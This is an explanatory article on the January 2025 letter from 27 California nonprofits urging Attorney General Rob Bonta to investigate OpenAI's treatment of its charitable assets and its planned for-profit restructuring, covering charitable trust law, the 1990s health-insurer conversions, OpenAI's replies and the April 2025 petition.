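# The January 2025 California nonprofit coalition letter on OpenAI's charitable assets

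## OpenAI's charitable status and the plan to restructure

On 29 January 2025, a coalition of 27 California-based foundations and nonprofits wrote to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaker, and LatinoProsperity, an advocacy group concerned with the Latino wealth gap, led the effort. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., still controlled the business when the coalition wrote. The letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), asked Bonta to investigate how OpenAI had treated its nonprofit assets and to go to court to stop a planned restructuring until those assets were properly protected.

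### Charitable trust and private inurement

A charity has no owners. Its donors receive no shares, and its directors may not treat its property as their own. When a California charity accepts assets, it holds them in charitable trust, which means it must use them for the purposes it has declared, as though each donor had written that restriction into the gift. The coalition set out the case law in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the formal complaint that followed the letter in April. A charity must keep to its declared purposes even when another use of its assets would also do good. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), for example, a California appeals court ruled that a corporation that had run a hospital for many years could not spend its assets on medical clinics.

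Private inurement is the flow of a charity's earnings or assets to insiders or other private persons. Federal tax law prohibits it for any organization exempt under section 501(c)(3), which covers charities. Courts look at who actually benefits and can find a violation even if no cash changed hands improperly. The petition cites a 1974 case in which a federal appeals court found inurement in a contract that gave a group of physicians reduced rent and control over a nonprofit hospital's patients and the income from those patients.

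OpenAI, Inc. accepted both rules in its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's Registry of Charitable Trusts. Under Article Third, the corporation's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it "is not organized for the private gain of any person." Under Article Fifth, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for public use. In 2020 OpenAI rewrote the purpose clause, dropping the aim of open-sourcing its technology and adopting its present mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI,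 roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

The same filing helps explain why enforcement falls to a public official. OpenAI, Inc. has no stock. Under the bylaws it filed in 2017, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members elected and removed the directors, so the board answered to itself. The intended beneficiary was the public, which cannot easily bring a lawsuit. California gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, along with the power to examine a charity's transactions, summon witnesses to testify under oath and demand its books. The state's Supreme Court described the role in 1964 as overseeing charities "as the representative of the public." Donors have already given their money away, and citizens with no special stake ordinarily have to persuade the attorney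 general to act. Elon Musk, an early donor and former director, instead sued OpenAI himself in 2024.

The coalition argued that Bonta has authority over OpenAI, Inc. even though it is a Delaware corporation. It said that Delaware law governs internal matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but that California has the stronger connection to the assets because OpenAI has always had its headquarters and built up its property there. California's supervision statute also expressly covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in the state. OpenAI had in effect conceded the point by registering, though it did so late. The registration form was due within thirty days of OpenAI first receiving assets, which the form dates to 7 January 2016, but the attorney general's office stamped it on 28 August 2017.

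### From research lab to capped-profit company

In its first years, OpenAI was a laboratory with no products or commercial revenue. It raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, as well as computing credits and discounts, according to its December 2024 post (OpenAI, 2024). Its leaders then concluded that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donations could buy, and estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

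Their solution was a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) announced in March of that year. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out as much as $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

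The coalition told Bonta that private investors could receive up to 100 times their money before the public saw any benefit. That multiple applied only to the first round. OpenAI said at the time that it expected lower multiples later, and according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated later caps with each investor, and chief executive Sam Altman put the figure in "single digits" by 2021. This is consistent with the coalition's later petition, in which Microsoft, the largest investor, takes 75 percent of profits until it recovers its $13 billion and then 49 percent, with 2 percent for the nonprofit, up to a cap of about $92 billion, or roughly seven times its investment. These figures are uncertain because they come from press and investor commentary rather than the contracts. If they are even approximately right, the cap limited returns much more than the 100-fold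 figure suggests, although investors would still receive a very large sum before most of the profits went to the nonprofit.

The 2019 change moved staff, computing resources and existing work out of the charity. Even the coalition called the arrangement "technically acceptable," because the nonprofit's board kept control of the company that received them. Whether the arrangement was acceptable therefore depended largely on whether that control was real. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff threatened to leave and Microsoft threatened to withdraw support. Altman soon returned, and several directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

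### The plan of 27 December 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. That valuation covered the whole business, in which investors and employees also had a share, although the coalition applied it to the nonprofit. The investment would reportedly turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years.

On 27 December OpenAI published its plan to turn the existing for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued mainly that it needed capital, because competitors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and investors on that scale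 wanted conventional equity. It also said the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. For OpenAI, that benefit would be its mission. A charity's directors, by contrast, must put its purpose first and have no stockholders to answer to. In its petition, the San Francisco Foundation interpreted the Delaware statute to mean that PBC directors owe the public no duty over the stated benefit, and that only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. With a large block of shares, OpenAI's nonprofit could presumably have sued, but only as an investor in a company it had once controlled.

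In its post, OpenAI did not give the size of the nonprofit's stake or say who would choose the PBC's directors. The coalition took the post to mean that the nonprofit would lose all control over operations. This is the natural reading, because the PBC was to run the business and OpenAI had complained that the old structure left the nonprofit with little to do beyond controlling the company. The Markup reported more cautiously, in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, that OpenAI had stopped short of saying that control would move. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) changed the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

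Bonta's office began looking into the restructuring before OpenAI made the plan official. Reuters had reported the plan's outline in September 2024, and on 6 December a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI. According to The Markup, Lamerdin cited the clause that irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose, and asked how the company intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what they were worth and what the restructuring would involve. The reply was due by 8 January 2025. The office would not say whether it had received one, citing an ongoing investigation. The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware since the upheaval of 2023, and Meta, a direct competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta on 12 December to stop the conversion. In its letter, the coalition thanked Bonta for his inquiry and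 asked him to widen it and speed it up.

### The health conversions of the 1990s

The coalition's main precedent came from health insurance. In the 1980s and 1990s, many nonprofit insurers and health maintenance organizations, which both insure patients and arrange their care, became for-profit companies. Regulators required some of them to hand the value of their charitable assets to new foundations. Two of those foundations, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, later signed the letter.

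The first case was Health Net, which had nearly 900,000 members and valued itself at $104 million when it announced in 1991 that it wanted to convert. A co-director of Consumers Union's west coast office, who campaigned on these cases, described the conversion in The American Prospect. The state's Department of Corporations rejected the valuation, rival companies began to bid, and Health Net eventually gave the new Wellness Foundation $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the shares in the for-profit. By 1996 those assets were worth $800 million to $900 million. Thirty-three executives had bought the other 20 percent of the shares for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million.

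Blue Cross of California took a different approach, which closely resembles OpenAI's plan. It proposed to move 90 percent of its assets into a new public company, WellPoint, with the nonprofit remaining as majority shareholder. Blue Cross called this a "restructuring" and argued that because the nonprofit would survive, it had not converted and owed nothing to a foundation. The Department of Corporations approved the plan in December 1992. Phil Isenberg, head of the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, later obtained a promise of at least $5 million a year in donations for twenty years, or $100 million in all.

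A new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the matter in 1993. *Stinging the Blues*, an independent account in *Governing* magazine, reports that Mendoza refused an offer of $100 million as far too low for the value the company had built up as a charity. Consumer groups supported him with protest letters, administrative petitions and legal analyses, much the same tools the OpenAI coalition would use. In September 1994 Blue Cross offered to endow a foundation with its WellPoint stock, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) valued at $2.2 billion. The critics objected again, because the old Blue Cross board would have run the foundation. The final settlement created two foundations with a total of about $3.2 billion. New, independent directors held a majority on the larger foundation's board, while old Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the smaller one's, under strict conflict-of-interest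 rules.

This history supports the coalition's central point, since a surviving nonprofit with a large shareholding did not, in the end, satisfy the state. In other respects the precedent fits OpenAI less closely than the letter suggests. The coalition credited pressure from the attorney general's office as well as the Department of Corporations, but both accounts give the leading part to Mendoza, who had authority over HMOs that no official has over AI companies. Governing also attributes much of the result to political blunders by WellPoint, which had insulted a key legislator and annoyed the governor, although it adds that the law was on Mendoza's side. The charities' purposes differ too. A health charity that loses its insurance business can still pay for health care through grants. OpenAI's purpose concerns how a particular technology turns out, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*,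 which also opposed the restructuring, argued that control over the technology's development was itself essential to the mission. On that view, no endowment could fully replace that control.

California wrote the lessons into law, first with a 1995 statute on HMO conversions and then with AB 3101, Isenberg's 1996 bill on hospitals and other health facilities. AB 3101 passed the Legislature unanimously, according to California Healthline, and took effect in January 1997. It added an article to the state's *Corporations Code* that requires a nonprofit operating or controlling a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control over them, to a for-profit company. The attorney general must first hold a public meeting, and may consider whether the price is fair market value, whether any private person stands to gain, and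 whether the proceeds will serve the original charitable trust.

In California, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's approval to complete a deal like OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI operates no health facility, so this requirement did not apply to it. To stop the restructuring, Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to rely on his general powers over charities and, if the company resisted, persuade a judge.

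## The letter's demands and the argument for them

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had complied with the laws on nonprofit assets, both in its past operations and in its planned restructuring. It also asked him to go to court to block the restructuring, which the San Francisco Foundation and its partners said should proceed "only if and when charitable assets can be protected." Protecting them would require an independent valuation and governance free of profit-seeking incentives. The coalition also requested a meeting and promised a formal administrative complaint, which it filed on 9 April 2025. The attorney general must respond to a petition of that kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

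The letter shows signs of haste. Its first page is misdated 29 January 2024, and a footnote on who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties ends with the placeholder "CITE". The coalition cited the missing statute in the petition, where it made much the same case at four times the length.

The demand to block the restructuring was conditional. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), a press release issued the same day, the coalition said the conversion should not go ahead unless OpenAI valued its charitable assets properly and reserved them for the public. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, put it more plainly in April in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*: "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted a proper accounting of the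 assets and an independent entity at the end of the process. The letter is ambiguous about whether its governance condition applies to the company or to the charity that would hold the proceeds, but Blackwell's remark suggests the charity.

### OpenAI's change of plan and its reply

OpenAI's detailed answer came in May and addressed the petition, not the letter. OpenAI had already changed its plan by then, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after its conversion to a public benefit corporation and would also own a large block of its shares. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. Altman said caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field of many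 strong companies.

Fortune (2025) described the announcement as a reversal. But the finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading OpenAI's latest funding round, told analysts that "nothing has really changed," according to Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page reply, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that explained how the nonprofit would control the PBC. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove any of them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. On this basis, the lawyers said that no conversion was taking place and that the petition rested on "factual misconceptions."

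Lovely, a freelance journalist who obtained the reply, objected that the coalition had correctly described the plan as it stood in April. The objection is fair, because OpenAI had written in December that the PBC would run and control its operations, and it did not withdraw that plan until 26 days after the coalition filed its petition.

The lawyers also defended the restructuring itself. They wrote that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, while many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, control of AGI would pass to companies with no charitable mission. Lovely noted that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, but both accounts can be true, since a round can attract more money than the company seeks even if some investors decline. The need for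 capital is a serious reason to change the structure, but it does not determine what the charity should receive in exchange.

In their reply, the lawyers criticized the coalition's motives more harshly, writing that its positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors" and repeatedly bringing up Musk. The coalition's arguments did partly overlap with his. In January it had endorsed a point from Musk's lawsuit, that a company gains an unfair advantage if it collects tax-exempt donations in its early years and becomes a for-profit when profits are near. In April it used Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets as a minimum valuation. The lawyers offered no evidence that the coalition was working with Musk, and Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, objected to the suggestion.

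### Which assets the charity holds

The coalition's argument starts from the claim that OpenAI, Inc. holds all its assets in charitable trust, which the certificate of incorporation supports. In the petition, the San Francisco Foundation also listed what the nonprofit had by 2019: staff, research, intellectual property including the language model GPT-2, and donations, which came to almost $50 million in 2018 alone.

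OpenAI's lawyers accepted the premise only for the sake of argument, noting that the parties to Musk's lawsuit were still disputing whether his donations had created an enforceable trust. They mainly argued that the coalition had misidentified the assets. In 2019, they wrote, the nonprofit transferred certain assets to the for-profit and received a capped equity stake worth their fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the board had requested. It also kept the right to whatever remained once investors and employees had reached their caps. The lawyers said that the nonprofit's charitable assets had since consisted mainly of these two interests, and that nobody had diverted either.

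If this is right, the technology stopped being the charity's property in 2019. The coalition would then have to show that the nonprofit got a bad price in 2019, or that it was about to get one now. The first was harder to show because the coalition had already called the 2019 structure technically acceptable. But the lawyers did not say how much the valuation was or who made it. They said OpenAI had reported the change to Bonta's office, and cited an annual renewal report of 30 November 2020, twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company. The coalition had asked Bonta to find out whether the two sides had negotiated at arm's length in 2019, and the lawyers' reply does not settle this.

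The lawyers also tried to distinguish the coalition's cases, which involved fraudulent telemarketing and nonprofits that allegedly handed their property to their own members. The facts are very different, but the coalition had cited these cases for the general rule of charitable trust, which the lawyers did not dispute. The change of plan did not affect this part of the argument.

### Authority over a Delaware corporation

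The coalition next claimed that Bonta could act even though OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing in a footnote that questions about the scope of Bonta's authority, and about whether California or Delaware law applied, were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both states.

This preserved the objection for a later lawsuit without provoking a regulator whose goodwill OpenAI needed. Five months later, OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General. The *Memorandum* recites his authority over out-of-state nonprofits "such as" OpenAI, Inc. and gives a San Francisco court jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement. The coalition's position on jurisdiction has held up well in practice, although no judge has ruled on it in this matter.

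### Investors' influence before the restructuring

The coalition argued in the letter that OpenAI had been drifting towards its investors' interests for years. It called the 2019 company a "suspect structure" because of the returns it offered. It also said that in 2023 several directors who had raised safety concerns came under pressure to resign, and that Microsoft had pushed for a new board by offering to hire Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The coalition did not mention that the board had just dismissed Altman. Including the dismissal would arguably have strengthened its case, because it shows that the directors tried to use their formal control and failed.

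The coalition argued in its petition that the nonprofit's control was nominal after November 2023. Federal courts have allowed charities to run joint ventures with for-profit partners as long as the charity keeps control, and they look past formal arrangements to see who is really in charge. In a 1999 case about a surgery centre, the US Tax Court held that a charity may be serving private interests if those interests control its assets "directly or indirectly." The coalition added that Altman had personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023, without telling the board. He gave up control of the fund in March 2024.

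OpenAI replied that Microsoft had never held a voting seat on the nonprofit's board and that its nonvoting observer had stayed less than a year. It said investors knew when they invested that the mission came before profit and that OpenAI might never make any. OpenAI also said that since the crisis it had added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. On inurement, its lawyers wrote that a charity may pursue its mission through a for-profit subsidiary even if employees and investors gain, and gave the example of Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also pointed out that Bonta's office had recently described tax-exempt status as a matter for the Internal Revenue Service when it declined to support Musk's lawsuit. Tong reported that refusal for Reuters in *California attorney general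 declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

These answers are more convincing on the law of inurement than on control. Private gain alone does not prove a violation, and the tax question probably did belong elsewhere. But the Mozilla comparison is limited, because the lawyers described Google and Yahoo as Mozilla's partners, whereas OpenAI's investors had a claim on most of its profits for years to come.

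The lawyers wrote that Altman had a "wave of support" in November 2023, and they rejected any suggestion that staff had acted for money. A former employee who signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Lovely that the denial was false, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at the time and people had millions of dollars at stake. This is one anonymous person's account, but the share sale makes it somewhat more credible.

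The 5 May promise that the nonprofit would stay in control made this dispute more important. The promise's value depended on whether the nonprofit's board could overrule the company's management and investors, and the only real test of that so far had gone badly.

### The balancing duty of a PBC

The coalition mainly objected that a public benefit corporation (PBC) cannot hold charitable property because it must balance the interests of the public and its shareholders. It called OpenAI's plan "on its face, a violation" of California's charitable trust principles. The coalition overstated one detail when it wrote that the PBC would give "equal consideration" to both groups. The Delaware statute requires a balance but does not specify how much weight each must receive.

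The directors' freedom to decide how much weight to give each interest is part of the problem. The San Francisco Foundation pointed out in the petition that under Delaware law, directors do not breach their duty of loyalty merely by failing to balance those interests, and that owning stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. Lovely adds that legal scholars have found no case in which a court held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission.

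The argument that a PBC can never hold charitable assets seems to conflict with the coalition's willingness to let a conversion proceed, since no valuation would fix that problem. The health conversions suggest a way to reconcile the two. When a charity sells its business for full value, the charitable trust applies to the proceeds instead of the business, and the buyer can run the business for profit. On this reading, the coalition's objection applies to a PBC that takes over charitable property without paying full value for it.

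OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would choose and dismiss the directors who did the balancing. This improved on the December plan and removed the coalition's strongest complaint, that the nonprofit would lose all control. But it left the balancing duty in place, as the lawyers acknowledged in the same passage. Under the existing company's operating agreement, the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. PBC directors would have no such priority, and the threat of dismissal would not change their legal duties while they were in office. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI employees and allies, told Lovely that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

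Bonta's office evidently found some merit in this argument. Under the memorandum of understanding, PBC directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On other issues, they still balance the mission against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests.

### The health conversions as a remedy

Finally, the coalition argued that California had solved this problem before. It wrote that the health conversions of the 1980s and 1990s had produced more than 60 new foundations with about $10 billion in initial funding. Public Citizen (2024) had already presented Blue Cross to Bonta as the key precedent four months before the letter.

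OpenAI's lawyers gave two reasons to set the precedent aside, the first being that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting. Blue Cross had said the same about its own restructuring, and the state eventually rejected that claim. OpenAI's argument was stronger after 5 May because its nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint directors, regardless of how much stock it held.

The lawyers' second reason was that the earlier actions had relied on the health-facility statute, which does not cover OpenAI. They were right about the statute's scope, but the conversions the coalition cited did not depend on it. The statute came after regulators had already obtained Health Net's foundation and Blue Cross's offer of stock. The precedent therefore shows what a determined regulator can negotiate more than what a court would have ordered OpenAI to do.

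### The value of the company and the value of the charity's interest

The coalition opened the letter by describing OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit "with a valuation estimated to be as much as $157 billion." The January press release explicitly gives that figure as the value of the nonprofit assets. By April the company's valuation had risen, and the headline of the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* referred to "up to $300 billion of OpenAI's charitable assets."

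Both figures are valuations of the whole business, not of the charity's interest in it. The charity owned a capped stake, a right to the profits left over after all the caps, and control. The reported Microsoft terms, if accurate, show how different this was from owning the company:

- Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. That would require about $17 billion in profit, and the nonprofit would receive nothing.
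- Microsoft would then take 49 percent, and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft had received $92 billion in all. That would require about another $161 billion in profit.

The nonprofit would have received a little over $3 billion of roughly the first $179 billion in profits. Its share would then have grown as investors reached their caps, until it received all further profits. Its financial interest was worth fairly little if OpenAI became an ordinarily successful company, but an enormous amount if OpenAI earned trillions. A valuer would have to estimate the chance of that unprecedented outcome and also put a price on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

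Other benchmarks are lower than the coalition's figures. In February 2025, the Musk group bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, about a third of the figure in the April press release. In January 2026, after the restructuring, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, though by then the foundation held ordinary shares in a more valuable company. The coalition's mistake exaggerated the sum at stake but does not undermine the legal claim, because the law protects whatever a charity owns.

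OpenAI's lawyers did not address the mistake. They rejected the request for a valuation on the ground that control was not changing hands. That answer was incomplete, because the nonprofit was still going to exchange its capped stake and its right to the leftover profits for stock, and a charity needs to know what it is giving up in such an exchange. OpenAI had promised on 5 May that independent financial advisers would support the size of the new stake. The demand for a fair price therefore still applied after the plan changed. Removing the caps may have made it more pressing, because the nonprofit would now share with other stockholders the very large profits that had been reserved for it alone.

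### Payment or control

Some of OpenAI's other critics thought price was the wrong issue. On 23 April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the coalition concentrated on fair market value for what the nonprofit gave up, while the new group asked whether giving up control could serve the nonprofit's mission at all.

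Not for Private Gain (2025) based its argument on the wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose, which building AGI is only one way to achieve. A nonprofit that controls a leading AI company can slow a release, refuse a deal or put safety ahead of revenue, and the attorneys general can hold its directors to their duty to the public. Under a public benefit corporation, shareholders would have that power of enforcement instead, and most of them would want more profit. The group concluded that "no amount of money" would serve the charity's purpose better than control, and that a board that gave control away would exceed its legal powers.

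The group listed six safeguards that the December plan put at risk:

- the priority of the mission over profit
- the directors' legally enforceable duty to the public
- the caps on investors' profits
- a majority of independent directors
- the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI builds
- OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first

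Altman had told Congress in 2023 that most of these features kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The group asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain why he now regarded them as obstacles.

Both campaigns complained that the nonprofit would lose control of OpenAI, and the coalition's petition asked for any valuation to include the worth of that control. But their remedies conflict. A foundation fully independent of OpenAI can spend its money freely but has no say over how the company develops AI. Running OpenAI gives a nonprofit that say, but keeps its wealth and directors tied to the company's success.

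Whether the nonprofit should take the money or keep control depends largely on how much a nonprofit board can really do. If one concludes from November 2023 that investors and staff will always prevail, there is good reason to take the money. There is also a good case for keeping control, if a stronger board could resist them and decisions about AGI matter more than grants.

OpenAI's new plan of 5 May addressed the former employees' objection more fully than it did the coalition's. Even so, *Not for Private Gain* found in a follow-up that month that the profit caps would disappear and the other five safeguards remained at risk. The coalition renewed its call for an investigation. Blackwell said in a statement that appears in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* that OpenAI should move its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests."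 A nonprofit that still controlled OpenAI could not meet that demand, however much stock it received.

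## The signatories and the growth of EyesOnOpenAI

Most of the 27 organizations that signed the January letter were California funders and social-justice groups whose main work had little to do with AI. Based on the list in the San Francisco Foundation's press release, about twelve make grants, and the rest organize, litigate or campaign. The head of the organization signed in nearly every case.

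### The January signatories

The grantmakers that signed included the San Francisco Foundation and the Los Angeles-based California Community Foundation, both community foundations, which pool gifts from many donors. The Weingart Foundation, the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, and the James Irvine Foundation, which tries to help low-income workers advance, also signed.

The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation had a closer connection to the argument because both were created through the health conversions. In the San Francisco Foundation's April press release, Richard Tate, who runs the Wellness Foundation, credited "the actions of forward-thinking Attorneys General." Corporations regulators had taken the lead, but his foundation was a working example of the remedy the coalition wanted. The California Health Care Foundation, which also came out of the Blue Cross settlement,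 signed neither the letter nor the petition.

The advocacy groups that signed included LatinoProsperity; the Asian Law Caucus and Public Advocates, which do civil-rights legal work; and PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers. Technology was central to only a few signatories. TechEquity, led by Catherine Bracy, campaigns on the tech industry's effects on workers and renters. The Kapor Foundation and Omidyar Network are funders built on technology fortunes, the first from the software company Lotus and the second from eBay. No AI safety organization signed. The former OpenAI employees and AI researchers who wrote to the attorneys general in April campaigned separately.

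The signatories gave two reasons for getting involved. Blackwell wanted OpenAI's resources to serve the public, especially the communities most exposed to harm from AI. Aguilar worried about the precedent for charities in general. A year later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that if OpenAI succeeded without real accountability, founders would learn that "the nonprofit structure is just a temporary convenience." Aguilar's concern helps explain why so many groups with no background in AI signed, since they depend on donors and the public trusting that charitable money stays in charitable use.

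The signatories may also have had a financial interest, since foundations and nonprofits might receive money removed from OpenAI's control. Under the petition's terms, most of them could not have received the money directly, because a charity would have needed the skills and track record to advance OpenAI's own purpose, which concerns AI. A new foundation could still have given them grants.

### How the group formed

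The Chronicle traces the campaign to the period after November 2023, when OpenAI began looking at structures that could weaken or end the nonprofit's control. Blackwell's San Francisco Foundation and Aguilar's LatinoProsperity led the group, and the foundation calls LatinoProsperity a co-chair. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, signed neither document but helped explain the coalition's case to reporters.

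The Chronicle does not say which of the three reached out first, or to whom. Existing ties may have helped. Aguilar sits on the boards of Innovate Public Schools, which signed the letter, and the East Los Angeles Community Corporation, which signed the petition, according to the author's note on Aguilar and Bracy's commentary for the news site CalMatters.

### The petition of April 2025

The coalition filed its promised complaint on 9 April 2025, ten weeks after the letter. The San Francisco Foundation's petition ends with 62 lines of signatories, but three organizations appear twice. Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California has two identical lines, two officers signed for the Kapor Foundation, and United Domestic Workers appears under two versions of its name. That leaves 59 organizations, close to the "about 60" that Bloomberg Law reported.

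Twenty-three of those 59 had signed the letter and 36 were new. Four January signatories are not on the April list: Catalyst California, the Latino Community Foundation, Strategic Actions for a Just Economy and the Weingart Foundation. The petition does not explain their absence.

Unions now joined the coalition. The California Teamsters Public Affairs Council signed, along with the Western States Council of the UFCW, which represents grocery and other food workers, and United Domestic Workers, a union of home care workers. National organizations also signed, including the civil-rights group Color of Change and the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which monitors how foundations give. Other new signatories worked on privacy, fair housing and jobs for people leaving prison. The longer list gave the petition more political weight, though Bonta would presumably have owed a response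 even with far fewer signatories.

The petition also asked for more than the letter had.

| Subject | Letter, January 2025 | Petition, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | OpenAI's past operations and planned restructuring | The same, with legal discovery and forensic accounting |
| Restructuring | Court action to stop it until the charitable assets are protected | A court order halting it until concerns about assets, control and purpose are resolved |
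| Accounting | No specific demand | A full account of all assets received, spent, invested and developed |
| Valuation | Independent | Must count the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI, and must come to at least $97.4 billion |
| Future of the assets | Governance free of profit-seeking incentives | Transfer of all charitable assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI |

The accounting would have shown what the charity gave up and received in 2019, which the coalition could not establish from public records.

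The demand to value control could have raised the price considerably, because buyers usually pay more for a stake that lets them run a company than for one that only pays a share of its profits.

The $97.4 billion minimum was the amount of the Musk group's February bid, which Altman had rejected at once. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham by a competitor and cited a report that Musk would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That condition weakens the bid as evidence of market value, since Musk evidently had aims besides buying the assets. But it does not show that the assets were worth less, and OpenAI's lawyers offered no figure of their own.

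The most far-reaching new demand was to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. The January letter had arguably left room for OpenAI, Inc. to keep the assets under better governance. By April the coalition argued that they would never be safe with the people who had, in its view, misused them. Recipients could be new or existing charities, but each would need a strong independent board and freedom from OpenAI's managers and investors.

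The proposal was less clear about what would be transferred. The petition calls for the transfer of "all charitable assets," which could include control of the company, while the press release refers to transferring their assessed value, which suggests money or shares. Aguilar and Bracy were more specific in their CalMatters commentary, written after OpenAI changed its plan in May. They proposed moving only the assets "unrelated to governance" to an independent charity and leaving oversight of the company with a more independent nonprofit board. This would have avoided much of the conflict between taking payment and keeping control.

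The petition also challenged OpenAI's 2020 decision to drop open-source technology from its stated purpose. The coalition cited a 1953 California Supreme Court ruling to argue that donations made before the change, and technology built with them, remained bound to the old purpose. The general rule is sound, but OpenAI had promised only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable," which left its directors a good deal of discretion. The coalition acknowledged reasons for concern about open-source AI and objected mainly that OpenAI had made the change for profit.

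The coalition included few AI specialists, but it gave considerable space to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing resources over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The coalition used the episode as evidence that the nonprofit could no longer protect its mission. The episode does suggest this, but Leike's account of the reasons is stronger evidence than the closure, because a company can close one team and continue the work elsewhere.

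### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

By then OpenAI was courting some of the same organizations. On 15 April, six days after the coalition filed its petition, OpenAI named five people to advise its nonprofit on charitable work. Three had held senior positions at foundations that signed the January letter. Robert Ross had been chief executive of The California Endowment, Daniel Zingale had been a senior vice president there, and Monica Lozano had chaired the Weingart Foundation. The others were Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Jack Oliver, formerly of the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group.

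Six days is a short time to recruit such a group, so the commission was probably not a reaction to the petition. But the January letter had been public for eleven weeks. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the board would use the commission's advice to "shape the evolution of the nonprofit well before the end of 2025," according to Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025).

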